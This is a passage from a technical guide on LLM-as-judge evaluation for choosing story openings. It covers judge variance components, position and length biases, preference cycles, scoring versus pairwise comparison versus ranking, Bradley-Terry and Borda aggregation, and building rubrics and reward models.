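The reversal rate depends heavily on the choice of items. Yagubyan deliberately used 29 pairs of good answers, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. About half the questions still produced almost no reversals (2.9% on average). The others averaged 23.6%, so an overall average describes neither group well. Writing was among the less consistent categories.

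Coefficients such as alpha also depend on how much the work being judged varies in quality. Zhu simulated a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and changed only how much the answers differed from one another. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 for the most uniform set of answers to 0.68 for the most varied. This coefficient differs from alpha in that it measures whether the items on a checklist rank answers consistently, but both are affected because even small errors are large compared with the differences between nearly identical answers. A judge's published reliability is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on someone else's drafts.

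### Splitting the variance

Knowing that a judge is unsteady does not show what to do about it. For that, it helps to write a score as a sum of four parts:

score = quality + judge's leaning + session effect + noise

Quality here means whatever all the judges agree on, so it includes any bias they all share. A leaning is one judge's lasting opinion of a particular draft, such as an editor's dislike of a story about boats. It is the part of the earlier bias term, b, that other judges don't share. The session effect is how much more or less than usual that judge likes the draft today, and noise is the part that changes with every call.

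Suppose that, across many drafts, quality has a variance of 1.0, leaning 0.6, the session effect 0.4 and single-call noise 1.0. The four parts are independent, so their variances add up to 3.0, and quality accounts for a third of the variance in a single score. Averaging scores divides the variance of each of the other three parts by the number of times that part was drawn independently. Ten calls in one session draw the noise ten times but the leaning and the session effect only once.

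| Judging plan | Quality | Leaning | Session | Noise | Share due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Ten calls to one judge in one session | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Ten calls to one judge, each in a new session | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 57% |
| Five independent judges, two calls each, one session per judge | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 77% |

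The last three plans all use ten calls per draft. Even a million calls to one judge in one session would bring the share only to 50%, because repeating calls doesn't reduce the judge's leaning or the session effect.

If two drafts differ in quality by one standard deviation, and every part of the score is normally distributed, one call for each draft identifies the better one 69% of the time. Ten calls to one judge in a single session raise that to 75%, and the panel of five raises it to 90%.

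The repeat test provides the data to estimate these numbers if it uses more than one judge and the judges give scores. The estimates come from the covariance, which measures how much two sets of scores for the same drafts vary together. In the example, two calls in the same session have a covariance of 2.0, because they share everything except noise. The covariance is 1.6 for calls to the same judge on different days and 1.0 for calls to different judges. Subtracting each figure from the one before it, starting with the total variance of 3.0, gives 1.0 for noise, 0.4 for the session effect and 0.6 for the leaning. The remaining 1.0 is the variance due to quality.

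The proportions vary a lot between real projects. When Yagubyan's judges scored answers one at a time, 44.7% of the variance was noise between repeated calls, so repeating the question was worthwhile. Dalerci and colleagues had one judge score 200 outputs ten times for each of several measures, and compared it with models from two other companies. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation within the one judge, which makes the variance roughly 4 to 16 times as large. In such a case, most of the benefit comes from adding judges. Those outputs were mostly summaries and answers about official documents, so a project on fiction should measure its own proportions.

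Quality's share also changes during a project. Early drafts differ widely, but a loop that keeps refining one opening soon produces nearly identical versions. If the variance of quality falls from 1.0 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, quality's share of a single score drops from 33% to 11%, even though the judge is as good as before. A panel of five still reaches 45%, so it makes sense to use few calls early and more later.

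### When judges make the same mistakes

The 77% in the table assumes that the five judges have unrelated leanings. Models trained on similar text, and given the same instruction, are likely to share some. If the leanings of any two judges have a correlation of r, the variance left after averaging over m judges is

0.6 × (r + (1 − r)/m)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the judges' opinions add a variance of 0.36 to the panel's average instead of 0.12, and quality's share of the variance falls from 77% to 65%. At a correlation of 1, the judges in effect share a single opinion, so averaging reduces only session effects and noise.

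Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much repeated votes from one model add. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation between a model's errors on repeated calls was between 0.66 and 0.97. By the usual formula for correlated votes, this makes five votes worth between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones. Predictions of the single-model juries' accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than one when they allowed for the correlation. The weakest judge, a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. This small gain is weaker evidence of correlation, because a majority of independent voters who are each right less than half the time would do worse than one of them.

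Panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Yang and colleagues gave all the models the same prompt, which may be part of the reason. Before adding a fifth judge, it helps to check whether the first four make their mistakes on different drafts.

### Keeping sessions comparable

The session effect in the worked example varies from draft to draft. On Tuesday a judge may like the lighthouse opening more than usual and the train opening less, which can change which one wins. A judge can also score every draft half a point lower on Tuesday, but this doesn't affect the ranking as long as all the scores come from that day.

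The harm comes from comparing scores across days. Suppose the *incumbent*, the current best draft, got 7.2 on Monday. On Tuesday the judge is half a point harsher, so a new draft that is better by 0.3 gets 7.0 and the loop rejects it. If the judge had scored both on Tuesday, the incumbent would have got 6.7 and the new draft would have won. The remedy is to rescore the incumbent in the same session as each challenger. This adds one extra call per round. A loop that skips this call and reuses the incumbent's old score is also likely to be relying on a lucky one, a problem known as the winner's curse.

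Comparing two measures of agreement between sessions can show which kind of change has happened. Alpha is calculated on the raw scores, so it falls if they all move together, while a rank correlation uses only the order of the drafts and is unaffected. If alpha is low but the rank correlation is high, the judge has become harsher or kinder, whereas if both are low, its preferences have changed. Dalerci and colleagues made this comparison for their three judge models. On faithfulness to the source, alpha was 0.51 and the rank correlation 0.55, and the two were similarly close on the other criteria. So the models differed over which outputs were better, and adjusting for harshness would have solved little. One model counted a statement as faithful only if it was explicit in the source, while another also accepted reasonable inferences.

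*Anchor items* are a fixed set of drafts that the judge scores in every session. They should range from poor to excellent and include some pairs for which the editor's preference is already known. If all the anchors drop by about half a point, the judge has become harsher, and one can add half a point to the new scores before comparing them with older ones. If the anchors change rank order, adding a constant won't work, and the new session needs more repeat judgements or a different judge. Anchors are also the simplest way to catch an unannounced model update, provided nobody uses them as examples for the writing model or tunes the judge to get them right.

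Too few anchors give false alarms. With m anchors and k calls for each one per session, the standard error of the estimated shift is

√(2 × (session variance + noise variance/k) / m)

With the variances from the worked example, scoring ten anchors once each gives a standard error of 0.53, which is too large to detect a real shift of half a point. Scoring the same ten anchors five times each reduces the standard error to 0.35. Scoring forty anchors once each reduces it to 0.26 and takes ten fewer calls, so using more anchors is more efficient than rescoring the same ones.

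### Steady judges that are wrong

None of these measurements shows whether the judge is right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly, but for a bad reason, because both accept papers according to how many references they list. Similarly, the Qwen 3 model that scored 0.992 for test-retest reliability was the most repeatable of the 16 judges, but it also had the strongest tendency to favour a draft for its position in the prompt, choosing one position in about 69% of cases.

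*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) compared how consistently models score the same text with how closely their scores match human ratings. Nine people and two small open-weight models scored 300 texts from 0 to 100, and each model scored every text three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the texts, but on the 60 writing tasks its scores correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.156). Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times for 92.3% of the texts, and its correlation on the writing tasks was 0.132.

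With 60 texts, the true correlation for LLaMA-3-8B could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. All the texts came from a very small GPT-2 model, and if most were similarly poor, that alone would lower the correlation. But the same judge reached 0.592 on factual questions with answers from the same small model, so weak texts are probably not the whole explanation. Larger judges may do better on better writing. Tiwari could see the problem only because people had rated the same texts.

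## Choosing between scores, comparisons and rankings

Once a judge's consistency is known, the next choice is whether to ask it for scores, comparisons or rankings. A *pointwise score* grades one draft on its own, such as 7 out of 10. A *pairwise comparison* picks the better of two drafts, and a *ranking* puts several in order in a single answer. These methods require very different numbers of calls to the judge.

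| Method | Calls for 4 drafts | Calls for 8 | Calls for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each draft once | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 12 | 56 | 210 |
| Knockout, each match in both orders | 6 | 14 | 28 |
| Rank the whole list once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sorting N drafts by comparing them in pairs takes roughly N log N comparisons, according to *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), against N² for comparing every pair. A knockout needs few comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best draft. If that draft has an 80% chance of winning each match, it has only a 51% chance of surviving three rounds.

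Ranking all the items in one call can cost much less than comparing them in pairs. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), a model ranked 15 engineering test cases in one call for $0.02. Comparing every pair, in one order only, took 105 calls and cost $0.47. The two rankings matched the reference order about equally well, with correlations of 0.864 and 0.854. Ranking 15 story openings in one call may work less well, because taste is harder to rank and the judge has more text to consider at once.

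### What scores lose

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether scores are good enough for choosing a draft. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four competent responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its favourites with those of a stored set of reference scores. The measure of success was

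recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

so 0% is no better than drawing lots and 100% is perfect. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Its recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time, when chance would give 25%.

The overall correlation was misleading because most of it came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get better responses than others, and these differences accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge that predicts these differences will have a respectable overall correlation, but that doesn't help it choose among four responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

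Ties caused further problems. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs within a prompt. Suppose four openings are really worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives each 85. Choosing the top-scoring opening then means picking one of the four at random, with an expected value of 0.74.

Easy examples can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good responses. Better judges did recover more, ranging from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts. But in a pilot where one model wrote all four responses, as it would when drafting openings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

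In a separate audit, Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare the two responses in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflated both recovery figures. The stronger evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied but the reference favoured one response. GPT-5 nearly always named a winner in these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that its scores had missed.

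In a stricter test, scores did better than comparisons, reversing the earlier result. With four responses per prompt and every pair compared, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from scores, while GPT-5 recovered 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 79.8% compares with 21% in the main test, so the prompts must matter a great deal. A project should therefore try both methods on its own drafts. Forty sets of openings for which the editor's favourite is known would be a reasonable start.

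### Turning wins into a scale

Comparisons produce wins and losses, and the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952, converts these into a strength for each draft. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two options of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the gap in strength is 1, the stronger option has a 73% chance, and if the gap is 2, it has an 88% chance. Suppose ten readers each compare three openings, one pair at a time, and half of them see each pair in the reverse order.

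| Opening | Wins against Lighthouse | Wins against Train | Wins against Storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | – | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Train | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |
| Storm | 2 | 4 | – | 6 |

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make these results most probable. A program can start with every strength at 0, which predicts ten wins for each opening. It then raises Lighthouse's strength, because Lighthouse won 15, and lowers Storm's, because Storm won 6. It repeats these adjustments until the predicted totals match the actual ones. Only the gaps between strengths matter, so one can set Storm's to 0, which puts Train at 0.44 and Lighthouse at 1.33. With these strengths, the model predicts that Lighthouse beats Train 71% of the time and Storm 79% of the time, and that Train beats Storm 61% of the time, all close to the results in the table.

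The strengths form a scale on which gaps add up, so the model can estimate the result for a pair that nobody has compared. If nobody had compared Lighthouse with Storm, we could multiply the odds of Lighthouse beating Train (7 to 3) by the odds of Train beating Storm (6 to 4). This gives 3.5 to 1, or 78%, close to the readers' actual figure of 80%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) converts strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. With Storm at 1,000, Train would have 1,077 and Lighthouse 1,231.

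However, estimates from thirty choices are imprecise. The gap of 0.89 between Lighthouse and Train has a standard error of about 0.57, so Train could still be the better opening. A draft that wins every comparison has no finite estimated strength, and the usual fix is to add a fraction of a win to each side of every pair.

The model also assumes that all the drafts lie on one scale. In the earlier example of a hundred readers, sixty preferred the spare draft, forty preferred the ornate one, and everyone ranked the middling draft second, so each pair splits 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry fit predicts 57% for neighbouring drafts and 63% for spare against ornate, which is close enough that nobody would suspect two opposed groups of readers. A single language model's preferences can also fail to fit one scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies,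 including in choices about moral dilemmas, that no single ordering with random noise could explain.

### Adding up rankings

When judges rank whole lists, the simplest way to combine their rankings is the *Borda count*. With four drafts, each judge's favourite gets 3 points, the second gets 2, the third 1 and the last 0.

| Draft | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 1st | 1st | 4th | 6 |
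| Train | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| Funeral | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 3 |
| Storm | 4th | 3rd | 3rd | 2 |

Train wins, although two of the three judges put Lighthouse first. The result suits a magazine that wants to avoid drafts some readers hate, but it depends on which other drafts are in the list. Without Funeral and Storm, Lighthouse beats Train by two points to one. A loop can therefore change the winner by adding weak drafts to its list, without improving anything.

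A draft's Borda points equal the number of times a judge placed it above another draft, so wins in pairwise comparisons can be counted the same way. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, counting wins gives the same order as Bradley-Terry. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, compared the two methods on news summaries. For each of four judges, the two methods' rankings agreed equally well with the human ranking. Bradley-Terry is worth the extra work when some pairs have more comparisons than others, or when the size of the gaps between drafts matters.

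### Position

*Position bias* is a preference for a draft because of where it appears in the prompt. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a model compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human-edited version won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, although repeated runs in the same order agreed closely.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, mostly favoured the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. A prompt that puts the brief directly before one of two openings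 could similarly bias a judge towards that opening.

Many judges are more consistent than this. When Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency, swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark.

The standard remedy for a judge's bias towards the first draft is to ask twice, swapping the order of the drafts. A draft wins if it is chosen both times; otherwise the pair counts as a tie. Suppose A is stronger than B by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and being first adds 1.0 on the same scale. A then wins 79% of the time when first and 33% when second, an average of 56%. Without the bias, it would win 57%. Swapping removes the bias almost completely, but a judge that always picks the first draft will produce only ties.

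Letting the judge declare a tie often made its verdicts less consistent when Zarei and colleagues tried it on its own. In six of eight settings, verdicts changed more often when the order of the two summaries was swapped, partly because a judge would call a tie in one order and name a winner in the other. Results improved when the judge also wrote an analysis of both summaries under each criterion before choosing. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either change. However, most of the verdicts that agreed were ties, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases. In a keep-or-discard loop, such a judge would nearly always keep the current version.

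Position bias matters less for sorting good drafts from bad than for choosing between similar ones. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on just 22% of all pairs, yet its final ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. This is reassuring for a first sort of varied drafts, but less so for a loop that keeps refining one opening, because almost all its comparisons are close.

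Order affects scores as well as comparisons. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's score depends on the order in which the prompt lists the possible grades and the criteria. In a comparison, a verdict that stays the same when the two pieces are swapped can still be wrong, because swapping corrects only for position, not for other biases such as a preference for ornate prose.

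### Length and style

Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. After they had each model revise its summaries to a fixed length, the figure fell to 57%. This does not prove that the judges were biased, because a longer summary can contain more of the article. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) offers a more direct check, because it is a dataset of long answers that people had already chosen between. GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times, and in 248 of those cases it had picked the longer answer. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench. The effect evidently depends on the task. A brief that allows 150 to 250 words leaves room for a large difference in length, but one can easily guard against the effect by trimming the drafts to within about 10% of each other before comparing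 them.

Comparisons are also more sensitive to style than scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers and had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing, but only 9% when scoring. On pairs that were equally good at following instructions, scoring produced ties at least 84% of the time, and comparing at most 7%. Scores are therefore less affected by style partly because they are coarse, and such coarse grades would also have missed many of the real differences in Landesberg's audit.

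### Going round in circles

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A keep-or-discard loop that starts with C would then replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, logging three improvements but ending where it began. Scores can't produce such a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Recent studies have measured how often comparisons produce one.

| Study | Judge | How it reached a verdict | Triples that form a cycle |
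|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of both orders | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Average of both orders | 20.9–22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Majority of three calls | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | Majority of three calls | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | Majority of three calls | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Three calls per pair | 0.8–4.1% |
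| Zarei and colleagues | Four models | Only pairs with the same winner in both orders | 0–1.7% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six models | Both orders, with split verdicts as ties | 0.0% |

A judge that flipped coins would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. The low rates for the last two studies suggest that many cycles come from close pairs whose verdict depends on which item is shown first. Few cycles remain once those pairs are counted as ties or dropped. Rather than cycles, Brocai and Becker mostly found triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this as an inconsistency, though it is reasonable if the gaps from A to B and from B to C are each too small to notice but the gap from A to C is not.

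Even a low rate of cycles among triples can affect many projects. Gupta and Kumar's judges compared eight summaries of each article, which makes 56 triples per article. Between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

Cycles can appear even when no judge has circular tastes. In the Lighthouse, Train and Storm example, if one randomly chosen reader decides each pair, the fitted strengths give an 18% chance of a cycle from noise alone. A panel can also produce a cycle when every member is consistent. If three judges rank the drafts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. More votes would fix the first kind of cycle but not the second, because there the panel has no favourite. In either case, comparing a new incumbent with one from several rounds earlier is an easy way to detect that the process is going in circles.

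Cycles also make it risky to compare every draft with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 language models by how often they beat a baseline model, and the order changed with the choice of baseline. When they instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the results, the correlation with a human leaderboard rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### Comparing with a reference

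A reference example gives the judge something concrete to compare drafts with. Saxifrage's *The Pairwise Gold Triad* describes a loop in which the judge sees a passage written by a person, the incumbent's version and a challenger's version, and picks the version more similar to the original. The author, Michael Taylor, had previously kept retraining the judge as the writing improved, so no two runs were comparable. In the new loop, the judge and the references stay fixed. Taylor wanted a program that wrote like him, so he removed the middle paragraph from about 20 passages in his own blog posts and had the program fill the gaps.

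This is a good use of a reference because likeness was the goal. The same approach also suits matching a house style or an established character's voice. However, a challenger replaces the incumbent if it wins more than half of the comparisons. With 20 passages, a challenger that is no better has a 41% chance of doing so. Requiring 15 wins would reduce that to 2%. The published code always shows the incumbent first, so any position bias favours the same side each time. The win rates are also less comparable than Taylor suggests, because winning 75% of comparisons against a weak early incumbent may be a smaller achievement than winning 55% against a strong later one.

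Judging drafts by their similarity to a reference rewards imitation, which is a problem if the aim is a good new story. If the reference opens with a storm described in short sentences, an opening that copies both will beat a better one about a train. It helps to use several references that are good in different ways, and to ask which draft the editor would rather buy, with the references only as examples of her standard. One test is to enter a close paraphrase of a reference as a draft. If it beats every other draft, including those the editor prefers, the judge is rewarding resemblance.

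Jia and colleagues pick one draft at random from each new batch and compare the rest with it, so that there is no fixed example to imitate. The standard rises as the writing improves, but each comparison shows only whether a draft was better than that one reference, and results from different batches have no common scale.

### Which method to use

For a decision within one session, the number of drafts is the best guide.

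| Drafts | Method | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compare them in both orders | 2 |
| 3 to 6 | Compare every pair in both orders and count wins | 6 to 30 |
| 7 to 20 | Rank the list five times, shuffled each time, add up Borda points, then compare the top three in both orders | 11 |
| More than 20 | Score each draft once, discard the clearly weak ones, then rank the rest | One per draft, plus 11 |

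Shuffling matters because rankings have position bias too. *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) describes reducing this bias by combining rankings of several shuffled lists. When scoring a large batch, keeping too many drafts is safer than keeping too few, since the best may be tied with a dozen others.

If the budget allows only one call per draft, scores are the natural choice, preferably with the leading drafts scored several times and their scores averaged. Landesberg's judge almost always produced a tie for first place after one round of scores, and averaging five rounds reduced this to 29% of prompts. If scores pick the editor's favourite more often than comparisons do in a trial on the project's own drafts, scores are the better choice at any budget.

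Comparing results over months requires a link between sessions. Scores can provide one if the judge also rescores the same set of anchor items each time. With comparisons, one can keep a ladder of old drafts, from poor to excellent, and fit a single Bradley-Terry scale to all the results. Xu and colleagues place a new item by comparing it only with items close to its estimated strength, which takes about log₂ M comparisons for a ladder of M items. With 16 old drafts, that is four comparisons, or eight calls if each pair is judged in both orders.

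## Building a judge from rubrics or human choices

Whether a judge scores, compares or ranks, it needs information about what the target evaluator likes. This can come from either a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a language model applies one by one, or a reward model trained on choices or edits people have already made. A rubric needs little data, and the editor can read and correct it. A reward model can learn preferences that nobody has put into words, but it usually needs a thousand examples or more, and the editor can't simply read what it has learned.

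### Turning a brief into criteria

Suppose the editor wants "an opening that makes subscribers read on". A judge given only this phrase has to guess what she means. A rubric replaces it with yes/no questions, such as "Does the narrator want something by the end of the first paragraph?" Each criterion should test one thing. "Vivid and concise" is a bad criterion because a draft can be vivid but long-winded. But criteria can be split too far. "Contains a question mark", for example, is easy to check but has little to do with suspense. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) lists "maximum viable atomicity" and reflecting the intent behind a request among the design choices that affect how well a rubric works as a reward.

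The rubric's score for a draft is a weighted sum:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

where g is 1 if the draft meets that criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve the list. A language model reads the task and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most drafts meet does little to tell them apart. For example, seven of eight openings for the lighthouse story might meet "is engaging". The model could narrow that to "the narrator wants something specific", which four meet, and then to "something stands in the way of what the narrator wants", which two meet.

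One filter then removes proposed criteria that largely repeat existing ones, and another removes any that favour the answers of a weak model, Llama-3-8B, over those of a stronger one, GPT-4o. The process stops when the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. On one benchmark, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The second filter assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which is doubtful for fiction. An editor's past decisions are a better guide. Suppose she kept one opening and cut the other in each of 20 pairs, and in 12 of those pairs only one opening meets the criterion "explains why the narrator came to the lighthouse". If the kept opening meets it in only 3 of the 12, she probably likes openings that hold the explanation back, and the criterion should go. However, a criterion unrelated to her taste would match her choices in 3 or fewer of 12 pairs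 about 7% of the time, and in 9 or more just as often. Among 30 such criteria, about two would look this bad by chance and another two would look good. The finished rubric therefore needs testing on pairs that weren't used to choose its criteria.

### Weights and overlapping criteria

"Sensory detail", "striking images" and "figurative language" are different phrases, but a draft that has one usually has the others. An ornate opening then collects three points for roughly one quality. Shen and colleagues show why this matters with an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong draft:

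error rate ≤ exp(−S² / 2V)

S is the weighted sum of the criteria's edges. A criterion's edge is how much more often it favours the better draft than the worse one. V is the variance of the weighted sum of the criteria's errors. Suppose a rubric has 16 equally weighted criteria that each favour the better draft 75% of the time, an edge of 0.5. If their errors are independent and each have a variance of 1, the rubric is wrong at most 14% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, that limit rises to 70%, which is too high to guarantee that the rubric does better than chance.

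Shen and colleagues estimate the correlations between criteria from unlabelled answers and reduce the weights of those that overlap. If three equally variable criteria have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and none with a fourth, each gets 0.60 times the fourth's weight. Together they still have 1.8 times its weight, so if all three measure ornament, ornament would still outweigh the other criterion. It is safer to merge such criteria by hand and use the method's weights for overlaps that nobody noticed.

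The table shows how often GPT-4o, using different rubrics, picked the better of two answers. JudgeBench has questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The other set contains people's choices on Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
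| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the prompt alone made the judge less accurate than a coin toss on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. But noise alone would only lower accuracy to 50%, so some criteria probably favoured the worse answer. Rubric writers should have plenty of real drafts in front of them, because it is hard to guess in advance how drafts will differ.

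The gains on JudgeBench provide little evidence about taste, because its questions have right answers. Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so the rubrics may have included some of Gemini's solutions. On the Arena choices, which reflect what people liked, the full method added 6.6 points, while the simpler rubric based on sample answers made the judge slightly worse.

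### Checkable requirements

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MADE, a system that optimises solutions against a rubric. MADE uses one model to split a request into yes/no requirements, another to write four candidate solutions, and GPT-4o to check each requirement and describe what is missing. The writing model then uses GPT-4o's comments to revise the candidates that meet the most requirements. This continues for three rounds.

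On DevAI, a benchmark of software projects, MADE's solutions met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system, GPT-Pilot. This comparison overstates what the loop achieved, because MADE's initial solutions met 48.5% and the three rounds of revision added only 13.4 points. Over the same rounds, the number of projects that met every requirement fell from two to one out of 55 (3.64% to 1.82%). A difference of one project may be chance, but the loop clearly met more requirements without finishing more projects. If the editor would reject an opening for failing a single criterion, the average number of criteria met is the wrong thing to maximise.

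MADE is weak evidence that a rubric can capture taste. Its requirements are questions such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" Almost everyone would agree on the answers, and a user who asks for a scatter plot mostly wants those requirements met. But a story's opening can have a narrator with a goal, an obstacle and a secret, and still be dull. Zhao and colleagues conclude that optimisation can now be used to pursue "describable qualities", but their benchmarks covered software, charts, instruction-following and general abilities such as planning, and they did not ask readers to judge anything. On the general abilities, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the same judge had guided the revisions and scored the results.

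### Aligning rubrics with expert writing

A rubric can also favour the wrong kind of writing from the start. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a project on "unslopping" AI text that Meta published in September 2026. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. Depending on the combination of writer and judge, the judge preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

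Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task, the machine-written section scored higher every time. The criteria rewarded breadth and smooth prose, and penalised the experts for things they had left out on purpose. The same could easily happen with fiction, because a good opening often depends on the writer holding things back.

To fix this, Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics, rather than each rubric separately. The process collects expert passages, generates machine-written alternatives, scores both, and changes the instructions until the expert passages score higher. A preliminary test used 52 paper sections, with eight papers for revising the instructions and five for checking them. On those five papers, the expert passages scored 4.2 points lower than the model's before any revision. They first scored higher in the fourth round, and were 2.76 points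 ahead after the seventh. Meta then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write text that scores well on the new rubrics.

Meta researcher Jason Weston announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", but the human evidence consists of 38 judgements. In blind comparisons based on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to its untrained version 16 times to 2. For stories, blind readers preferred it 19 times to 1. These results are too lopsided to be luck, but neither comparison includes the expert originals, so they don't show whether people share the rubrics' preference for expert writing. For Wikipedia articles, the training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training.

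The method also assumes that the expert's version is always better. A rubric could favour that version just by recognising the habits of machine prose, and it would then be no help in choosing between two machine-written openings. This problem doesn't arise with pairs in which the same model wrote both versions and the editor kept one.

### Learning from votes

A reward model assigns each draft a number, r, and training adjusts the model so that drafts people chose get higher numbers than drafts they rejected. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula:

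loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r of chosen − r of rejected))))

The loss is 0.69 if the two drafts get the same score, 0.13 if the chosen draft scores 2 points higher, and 1.31 if the chosen draft scores 1 point lower.

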